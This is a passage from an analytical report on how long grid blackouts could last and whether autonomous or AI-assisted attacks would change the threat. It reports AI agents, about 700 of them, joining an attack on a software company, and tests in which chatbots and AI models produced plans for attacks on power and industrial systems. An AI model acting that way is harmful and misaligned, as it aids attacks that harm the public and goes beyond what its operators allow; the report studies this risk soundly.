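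If the region could instead import only 300 MW, and its demand averaged 650 MW and never fell below 300 MW, customers would each lose power for more than half of the 18-month wait for a transformer, or about 7,000 hours. The wait is the same in both cases, so delivery time alone isn't enough to estimate the length of a blackout. That also requires knowing how much of the demand the surviving equipment could carry each hour.

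Partial service would also change over time. Crews could find more routes for power, bring in small generators and repair the less damaged machines, and large users could move or close. Demand might fall as people left, just as it fell in Ukraine when factories shut. None of these changes replaces a transformer, but each reduces the number of hours in which a missing one leaves demand unmet.

### Spares and who can use them

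A compatible spare can shorten the wait from years to weeks. Andre Pereira, who manages the Energy Department's transformer programme, estimates in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (2026) that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large power transformers per design, so a company that loses one cannot count on a neighbour having a match. The largest units weigh about 400 tons, and moving one may require special vehicles and a route with bridges strong enough to carry it.

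American utilities share spare transformers to speed recovery. Under a programme the Edison Electric Institute started in 2006, members agree to sell spares to one another if a terrorist attack leads the president to declare an emergency. Public descriptions of such programmes tend to give more detail about the rules than about the spares available.

*Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Energy Department could do more to help industry keep adequate reserves. The department's own ideas included encouraging smaller utilities to join the sharing schemes, which implies that some had not joined.

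Whether the reserves are adequate depends on the mix of spare transformers as well as their total number. If a pool held 60 spares in six groups of ten, interchangeable only within each group, it could replace 60 losses spread evenly across the groups but only ten if every lost transformer belonged to the same group. Utilities in a second region attacked on the same day would draw on the same pool.

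The Energy Department is trying to make transformers more interchangeable. In December 2024 it chose nine projects to share more than $20 million for prototypes, including flexible designs that could serve in more than one place. It was still negotiating the awards in April 2026, according to Pereira's slides from that month.

### How long a new transformer takes

In 2010, before the current shortage, large power transformers took 5 to 12 months to arrive from American factories and 6 to 16 months from foreign ones, according to a 2014 Energy Department study cited in *The Aging Transformer Fleet*, an article in the trade publication Reliamag. In periods of high demand, the wait rose to 18 to 24 months.

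The 18-month figure in the 2013 FERC email plausibly came from that range. The same reasoning would now predict a blackout of two to four years.

Waits for new transformers have grown much longer in recent years. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, found that buyers could wait two to four years, and that one large American factory was quoting five years. It cited figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie showing that average lead times rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. The IEA surveyed leading companies and found waits of up to four years for large power transformers, with average lead times almost double those of 2021.

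The shortage has since started to ease. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives 2026 lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. The consultancy expected nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new manufacturing capacity to open during the year, with the largest share in the United States. That would be enough for nearly 400 transformers of 500 megavolt-amperes each if factories made nothing else. According to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, Rystad found that buyers were also turning to countries with spare manufacturing capacity, including Turkey, China, South Korea and India. Prices and lead times were still above pre-2020 levels.

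The smaller distribution transformers that supply streets and small towns are also a bottleneck. Pereira reports that they used to take months to arrive and now take years, and counts more than 80,000 configurations in use. A country could repair its high-voltage network and still have neighbourhoods waiting for transformers.

All these figures describe ordinary orders, which spend much of the wait in a queue. If a factory makes four large transformers a month and has 100 on order, a new customer waits 25 months. A government could move an emergency order to the front, and the 5-month waits of 2010 suggest that a factory can build a transformer quickly when it has room. But if a country needed 40 replacements at once, that factory would take ten months to make them, and every other customer would wait ten months longer. Published lead times don't separate the queue from the building time,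 so they can't show how long a country would wait after an attack.

### The US emergency over foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over the foreign supply of equipment for the bulk power system. The declaration is a legal finding that lets the government restrict trade, and does not mean that the grid had failed or run out of parts. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that foreign equipment might contain hidden ways for another government to access it remotely, and that a break in trade could cut off supplies.

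The order bans buying, importing or installing foreign-made equipment, including substation transformers, from suppliers with ties to a country that is under a US arms embargo or sanctions, or that the energy secretary has added. The ban applies only if the secretary has found that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk, and only to deals begun after 26 August. The secretary may also publish a list of approved suppliers.

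Trump's order on power equipment probably has little immediate effect on transformer supply for most buyers. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counted 24 countries that the order covers and judged that few of them apart from China usually supply the power industry. South Korea, India and Turkey, which have spare factory capacity, should therefore be able to keep selling unless the secretary adds them. Losing access to Chinese factories would still push some buyers into the queues for transformers made elsewhere.

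Equipment already in service could matter more, because the order lets the secretary require owners to isolate, disconnect or replace foreign equipment installed before August. If many large transformers were affected at once, their owners would compete with a damaged region for factory slots and spares. The secretary must first consider reliability and the availability of secure replacements, and the order allows for gradual compliance. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the practical effect depends heavily on the Energy Department's decisions, rules and licences. The rules are due by 24 December 2026.

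In the long run, the policy could help if it leads companies to open more transformer factories in the United States, because recovery from a blackout would then not depend on shipping from abroad. Until those factories open, a ban on some suppliers can only lengthen the wait for transformers.

### A week without power for 100 million people

One scenario in the debate over autonomous attacks leaves 100 million people without power for a week, a total of 16.8 billion person-hours.

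Measured in person-hours, the largest outage caused by a peacetime attack was probably Berlin's in January 2026. It left about 106,000 people at some 47,200 homes and businesses without power. If all of them had waited the full 100 hours, the total would be 10.6 million person-hours. The week-long scenario is nearly 1,600 times larger. Many Berliners got their power back early, so the true ratio could be as high as 4,400.

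The Moore County attack came close to the Berlin attack in person-hours without power. It cut power to 45,000 customers for four days, or 9.7 million person-hours at 2.25 people per customer. The Cannes attack affected far more people, about 360,000 at the same ratio, but for only five hours, or 1.8 million person-hours.

Accidental blackouts come much closer to the scenario. More than 50 million people lost power in Spain and Portugal in 2025. If each had been without it for 16 hours, the total would be 800 million person-hours, one twenty-first of the scenario's total. A generous estimate for the 2003 blackout is 50 million people without power for 30 hours each, or 1.5 billion person-hours, about one eleventh.

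The scenario's total is larger than that of the 2003 blackout mostly because its outage lasts longer. If 100 million people lost power and recovered as they did in 2003, with 90 per cent waiting 20 hours and the rest four days, the total would be about 2.8 billion person-hours, a sixth of the scenario's 16.8 billion. Reaching the scenario's total would require almost everyone to stay without power for a week, which a cascade that left the equipment intact would probably not cause.

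### Which durations rest on evidence

In blackouts that hit tens of millions of people, measured restart times ranged from several hours to about four days in the slowest places. These times apply to grids that still have most of their equipment intact and can restart using power from neighbouring grids or from parts of their own network that stayed live.

There is also evidence of disruptions lasting months, but only in particular areas. Parts of the Gulf Coast waited that long for power after the 2005 hurricanes. Ukrainians have lived with shortages for years under repeated attack, but the whole country has not been without power for months at a time.

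Market surveys and quotations consistently show that a large transformer now takes more than a year to get, and sometimes several years. It is an assumption that these waits would lead to a national blackout lasting weeks, months or 18 months. Justifying it would require calculating how much demand the surviving network could carry, and no one has published that calculation for the losses in the nine-substation claim.

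Grid operators could supply much of the missing information. They could simulate a restart with several large substations out of use and publish how much demand they could reconnect after a day, a week and a month. Realistic black-start tests would show whether the generators those simulations rely on actually start. Owners of spare transformers could report how many they hold in each broad voltage class and how many of their members' transformers each spare could replace. Manufacturers could report how fast they can build a transformer if they give it top priority. If that took six months, the longest estimates of recovery time would be much less plausible. If it took three years, recovery time would depend on how much power the surviving network could carry.

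## What autonomy changes

Autonomy could change who can attack a grid, how many sites they can reach at once and how long they can keep going. It doesn't change the effects of the damage. A destroyed transformer takes just as long to replace, and the surviving lines share the power in the same way. People who argue about this often use "autonomous attack" to mean several different things.

### Five meanings of "autonomous attack"

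The phrase "coordinated, low-cost autonomous attacks" can mean that the weapon is cheap, that the attacker stays far away, that no pilot steers the weapon, that many machines act together, or that AI helps plan the attack. None of these properties requires the others. A cruise missile, for example, steers itself but is expensive. Each property could ease a different limit that past attackers faced.

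| Property | Limit it could loosen | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | Money | Damage that outlasts rerouting and repair |
| Action at a distance | Risk of capture at the site | Freedom from arrest before or after the attack |
| Independence from a pilot | Trained people | Targets whose loss matters to the wider grid |
| Coordination of many machines | Number of accomplices | Success at many sites within minutes |
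| AI help with planning | Expertise and time | The means to carry out the plan |

Cost has rarely limited peacetime attacks on grids. The attacks that blacked out Moore County and parts of Berlin used no drones and probably cost very little. Cheap drones matter more in a long campaign, because attackers can afford to hit smaller targets and to attack repeatedly, as Russia has done in Ukraine.

Attacking from a distance would not have protected the plotters in Baltimore and Tennessee, who revealed their plans to an FBI informant or undercover employees. It might have let the pair behind the 2022 attacks in Oregon and Washington continue for longer. Distance therefore matters mainly for the exhaustion view, which depends on attackers sustaining their attacks.

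An attacker using weapons that need no pilot doesn't have to recruit or train one for each machine. The Energy Department's cybersecurity office warned that AI could enable "autonomous control of devices for physical attacks" and help less sophisticated adversaries, Utility Dive reported. Autonomy does not increase the harm a drone does by attacking an unimportant site.

Coordination matters most to the nine-substation claim, because that claim requires nine successful attacks on the same day. If each attack had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all nine would succeed only 39 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, the chance would fall to one in 512. More machines would improve these odds only if the sites were interchangeable. If 18 sites were equally important and losing any nine would cause a collapse, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each would disable at least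 nine about 59 per cent of the time. How much swarms help therefore depends on how many different combinations of substations would cause a collapse, a number FERC never published.

AI could supply the planning expertise that the extremists in Ohio and Baltimore seem to have lacked. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that, in tests in spring 2026, all four of the most used chatbots gave investigators information that could help someone carry out an attack, in two cases on the grid. GAO tested for attacks that would cause economic harm, which is much easier to do than setting off a cascade.

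The cybersecurity company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan cyberattacks on industrial systems (Sabin, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, 2026). Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 called for a complete plan. Three models produced one in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent. Among models that anyone can download, the best from outside the United States succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time and the best American one 5.2 per cent.

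Frenos gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker would have to gather, and the tests went only as far as a plan. The company also sells security to the operators its findings might alarm, and it did not name the models. But its researchers guided the models with fairly simple software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thought better tools could have raised the scores. If a downloadable model reaches 90 per cent, its developer will not be able to withdraw it.

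### How autonomous the drones of 2025 and 2026 were

Russia and Ukraine have launched tens of thousands of drones at each other's territory, but public counts do not separate the drones that people steered from those that flew alone. Both sides' long-range drones generally fly to locations chosen before launch, so they are autonomous in the narrow sense that a cruise missile is. Officers still decide which targets to attack, when, and with how many drones.

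The drones that blacked out Crimea and much of Khartoum flew long distances and were cheap enough to launch in large numbers or repeatedly. Accounts of the attacks do not describe drones choosing their own targets or dividing them up among themselves. In Crimea, where Ukraine launched at least 450 drones in one night, military planners coordinated the attack. The wartime record is therefore good evidence about cheap drones at scale, but very weak evidence about machines that can organise an attack for a small group.

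An official blamed the strike in Khartoum on a paramilitary force, which makes it a partial exception to the rule that only states carry out such strikes. But that force had far greater means than the people behind any peacetime attack on a grid.

There is even less evidence from peacetime. The two American cases involving drones caused no outage, and drone swarms have attacked the American grid only in exercises.

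GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input among emerging trends. In one case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack and broke into several devices. In March, Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior Energy Department official, said the grid offered adversaries "a growing surface of attack". *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid up to that point. By August, a wave of attacks was hitting critical infrastructure and AI was making everyday utilities easier to attack, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026).

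### The GovAI study

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how large a blackout a cyberattack would have to cause to do $100 billion of economic damage. Its estimate is 100 million people without power for a week, which implies damage of $1,000 per person, or about $6 for every hour that each person goes without power.

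A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The December 2015 attack on a Ukrainian utility cut off 225,000 customers for several hours, according to *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. At 2.25 people per customer, it would take about 200 attacks of that size to reach 100 million people. A week is also 28 to 56 times as long as the Ukrainian outage, if "several hours" means three to six. Together, these differences make the scenario 5,500 to 11,000 times larger.

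Van der Merwe examined two ways a cyberattack might cause a week-long blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and sustain it. Sustaining it is probably harder than triggering it. Operators restored most of the lost power within a day after the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, so an attacker would have to keep undoing their work for a week.

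Neither route has a single technical step so hard that an AI system able to do it would make the whole attack possible. Van der Merwe concluded that the main constraint is organisational, because an attacker would have to coordinate many different capabilities across dozens to hundreds of targets. The attackers of 2015 spent about six months preparing before they struck one utility. Striking 200 on the same day, with that much preparation for each, would take a very large staff or software that can do the same work.

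This led van der Merwe to doubt that the $100 billion scenario is a useful warning sign. AI developers can decide in advance to add expensive safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, but van der Merwe sees little sense in tying those safeguards to this scenario. He argues that an AI system that let low-skilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to do it, and outside an active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them. Making the attack easier for them would have an unclear effect on the risk.

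The study found that attacks causing $10 billion in damage are qualitatively easier, and suggested that they might make better thresholds. At the same rate of $6 per person-hour, $10 billion corresponds to about 1.7 billion person-hours. This is slightly more than a generous estimate for the 2003 blackout, so an accident has already come close to that scale. Damage does not rise evenly with the length of an outage. A hospital with three days of generator fuel may get through the first day unharmed and be in serious trouble on the fifth.

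Coordination is also the constraint that AI agents seem most likely to loosen. A finding by the research groups METR and Redwood Research weakens the study's conclusion somewhat. They found that about 700 AI agents joined one attack on a software company in July 2026 (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). However, those agents shared a single target, and the grid scenario needs many targets.

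MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America, describes a coordinated cyberattack on 30 small generating facilities by Sandworm, a group that it says Russia sponsors. This was apparently the December 2025 attack that Poland's prime minister said the country had stopped, as reported in ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The attackers ruined key equipment at one site but caused no blackout. A capable group can therefore break into 30 sites at once, but if the sites are small, the attack may not cut off any customers.

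Two other attacks on Ukraine, using the Industroyer malware, caused local blackouts that lasted hours. Cardenas, a researcher at UC Santa Cruz, said that no cyberattack had yet caused a system-wide collapse (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). He expected such a collapse to leave a whole country without power for several days. That is close to the measured restart times for accidental collapses and much shorter than the months popularly claimed.

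### From software to physical attacks

Physical attacks have come closer to the scenario than cyberattacks have. The January 2026 fire in Berlin caused 3.8 million to 10.6 million person-hours of outage, while the 2015 cyberattack caused 1.5 million to 3 million on the assumptions used above. Wartime attacks have come much closer. If Russia's strikes in November 2022 left 20 million Ukrainians without power for a day, the total was 480 million person-hours, or one thirty-fifth of the scenario's.

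Protect Our Power (2023), an American advocacy group, argued that drones could cause more disruption than cyberattacks, and for longer, because they can destroy valuable equipment over a wide area. The point about duration is sound, because switching to manual control cannot fix a burnt transformer. After the 2015 cyberattack, Ukrainian operators restored power within hours by making that switch, although they worked under constraints for a long time afterwards.

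The coordination constraint probably applies to physical attacks too, but less strongly. Cyberattackers need a wide range of skills because they have to understand many different companies' systems, and physical attackers may need fewer. But software costs almost nothing to copy, while a physical attacker needs a weapon for every site and a way to avoid the police in the meantime.

Past attacks suggest that, without cascading failures, a physical version of the scenario would involve roughly 550 to 2,000 sites to cut off 100 million people. The two substations in Moore County served about 50,000 people each, and the two attacks near Cannes cut off about 180,000 people each.

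A cascade could spread the outage much further from fewer sites, but the outage would last a week only if enough lasting damage prevented a restart across most of the area. Even the nights when Russia damaged 25 or 26 sites in Ukraine did not have this effect, though Ukraine had air defences and practised crews.

Van der Merwe's main result therefore seems to hold for physical attacks too. There would still likely be at least dozens of targets, and an attacker would need to succeed at most of them within a short time.

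### What the industry rehearsed

Grid companies have begun to practise for drone attacks. The American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025) reported that more than 370 organisations took part in NERC's GridEx VIII exercise on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023. *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (RTO Insider, 2026) reports that the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. NERC published its lessons from the exercise on 2 March 2026.

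In one part of the scenario, several drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station, causing extensive load shedding, according to *NERC*, an Unmanned Airspace article about the report. Organisers write such scenarios to strain the players, so this does not predict the effects of a real attack. Load shedding is also milder than a collapse, as Britain's 2019 outage showed.

Participants struggled more with the rules on drones than with the physics. Several government agencies had issued guidance, and companies could not easily tell which laws applied to detecting drones or which equipment they could legally use. NERC recommended that the US and Canadian governments work with industry to identify which technology is lawful, and that they state what help companies can expect during an attack. It also wanted clear guidance on restricting flights over critical infrastructure.

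A smaller exercise in Grand Forks, North Dakota, had a similar result a month earlier. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law ran a three-hour scenario in which one drone swarm attacked people leaving a hockey game, another cut power to the whole town and the surrounding area, and a third damaged a nearby air base. The exercise showed how a coordinated attack could overwhelm local, state and federal responders, according to ThreatBeat's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation*. Few places had records of normal drone traffic to compare with a suspicious flight, and responders were unsure which detection methods the law allowed.

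The scenario assumed the town's blackout, so the exercise provides little evidence about how well the local grid would have held. It is better evidence about recovery. If police are busy with casualties elsewhere, repair crews who need them to clear a site will start work later. Simultaneous attacks on different kinds of target could therefore lengthen an outage without doing more damage to the grid.

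### The law on stopping a drone

American law treats a drone much like any other aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration allows very few people to interfere with one in flight. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told Utility Dive that the restrictions and penalties make utilities reluctant to act against drones in the air. Utilities use detection equipment to learn normal traffic patterns, but may deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late".

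The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, expanded domestic counter-drone authority and set up a framework for state and local police to "detect, track, and mitigate" credible drone threats. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, which sells airspace security, expected this to make it easier for utilities to work with local authorities.

The change helps most at a site that police already guard, or when a warning comes in time, and less at a substation far from any police station. In 2026 the Edison Electric Institute was still seeking changes that would let companies limit drone flights near critical facilities and stop drones that enter their airspace. But giving thousands of privately run sites the right to bring down aircraft would endanger legitimate flights, and most drones near the grid are not attacking it.

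### Protection, dispersal and defensive AI

Barriers around equipment work whether a person or software flies the weapon or plans the attack. They have helped in Ukraine, but their cost is one reason NERC has resisted a minimum standard for every transmission substation. CIP-014 lets the owners of critical substations decide whether to plan for drones, so protection depends on each owner's foresight, which is a weak defense against a threat that changes quickly.

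Spreading generation across many small sites can make attacks harder to coordinate. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that works for the US government, argued that solar panels, batteries and dispersed control systems can multiply the number of targets an adversary would have to disrupt to cause a blackout. Ukraine's small generators have survived far better than its large power stations. But customers still depend on lines and substations, and MRO took the attack on 30 small facilities as proof that such generators are now targets too. Dispersal also helps less against cyberattacks if a few companies control large numbers of small devices.

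AI strengthens cyber defence as well as attack, and analysts disagree about which gains more. *AI and Cybersecurity* describes defenders using AI to find flaws in source code and search large amounts of network traffic. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, an initiative to use the most advanced AI models to find and fix weaknesses before adversaries exploit them (S&P Global, 2026). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that small and medium-sized organisations, which run much of the country's critical infrastructure and are short of money and experts, stand to benefit most.

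*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, argues instead that the cost of AI may favor attackers. The most powerful AI uses a lot of computing, so a defender may be unable to afford to check every system, while an attacker need only pay to check some of them. If checking one system costs $1,000, a company with 10,000 systems must spend $10 million to check them all, but an attacker can check 100 of them for $100,000. An attacker who needs hundreds of targets, as in a blackout on the GovAI scale, loses much of this advantage.

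*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that human operators stand between a digital intruder and the physical equipment, and that they help a system recover. Companies that hand more of this work to AI could remove a barrier that limited the damage in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid.

### Deterrence and intent

The actors most able to black out a large part of the United States have strong reasons not to. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attacker with the skills of a leading state cyber agency. The attacker wants to be able to knock out a large part of the US grid in a future crisis, causing billions of dollars in losses, without triggering unequivocal retaliation. The modelled attack cuts off power to about a million customers, or about 2 per cent of the 100 million people in the GovAI scenario.

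The limit weakens once countries are already fighting. Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid for four years. According to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, the United States reportedly used a cyberattack to switch power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, to support the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. But when CSIS assessed the Iran conflict, Iran had carried out only limited disruptive cyberattacks, apart from one on a medical technology company. Iran may have been deterred, lacked the capability or had plans it had not yet used, and the public record does not show which.

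Groups with no territory to defend have less to lose from retaliation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that small non-state actors may be more willing to attack critical infrastructure because they fear retaliation less and face less accountability. This would make AI more dangerous in their hands than in a state's, even if AI added less to their capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace. A state that could hide its part in an attack might also fear retaliation less.

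In practice, however, few attackers have been willing to cause a grid collapse. Most peacetime attackers had smaller aims, and a cheap drone does not give a burglar a reason to black out a region.

### The case that autonomy changes the threat greatly

For most of the past decade, the few people who wanted to cause a national blackout could not organise one, and the states that perhaps could had reasons not to. This gap between intent and ability has protected the grid at least as much as its engineering has. Autonomy threatens that protection by letting a small group carry out attacks that used to need many people.

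The more people a plot involves, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose that each member has an independent one in ten chance of doing so, by boasting, changing sides or making a mistake. A plot with ten members would stay secret 35 per cent of the time, and one with two members 81 per cent. If machines and AI agents did the work of the other eight, police would lose their best source of warnings so far, the plotters' own conversations.

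Autonomy could also increase the number of simultaneous losses. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI programs could coordinate assaults on many targets at once and adapt to defences. Simultaneous attacks would leave operators no time to adjust between losses, so NERC's single-site simulations are little reassurance against such attacks.

Autonomy would matter even if an attack cut power to fewer than 100 million people. A week without power in several cities in winter would be a larger disaster than any peacetime attack has caused. The pace of AI progress is another reason to think autonomy matters. Frenos found that a few models could already plan attacks on industrial systems nine times out of ten, and its figures for the other models may be out of date within a year.

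### The case that it changes little

Critics of this view can accept its claims about access and still doubt that autonomous attacks would cause a national blackout. Autonomy allows more attempts, but a national blackout depends on what happens after the attempts succeed. The grid's defences and restart procedures work the same way whatever caused the loss.

The war in Ukraine is the best test of cheap weapons used in large numbers, and even an army's campaign there has not caused a grid collapse lasting months. A small group with better software would still have far fewer weapons than an army. It would also have to do its damage early, because after the first large attack, governments would probably use police, troops and emergency powers to protect the most important sites.

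The same argument holds that attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, rather than because attackers lack money or skill. The attackers in Moore County, Berlin and Cannes showed that a few people with simple means can black out a town or part of a city, so such attacks would already be far more frequent if many people wanted to make them. Planning help from a chatbot therefore removes an obstacle that few would-be attackers have run into.

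The case against a great change is weakest in its reliance on Ukraine, which has air defences and repair crews that a country at peace lacks. The main weakness in the case for a great change is its assumption that machines can replace accomplices in a physical attack, which nobody has yet shown outside a war or an exercise. The closest peacetime instance is the pair of attacks in Germany in September 2026, which came hours apart and did not bring down the grid.
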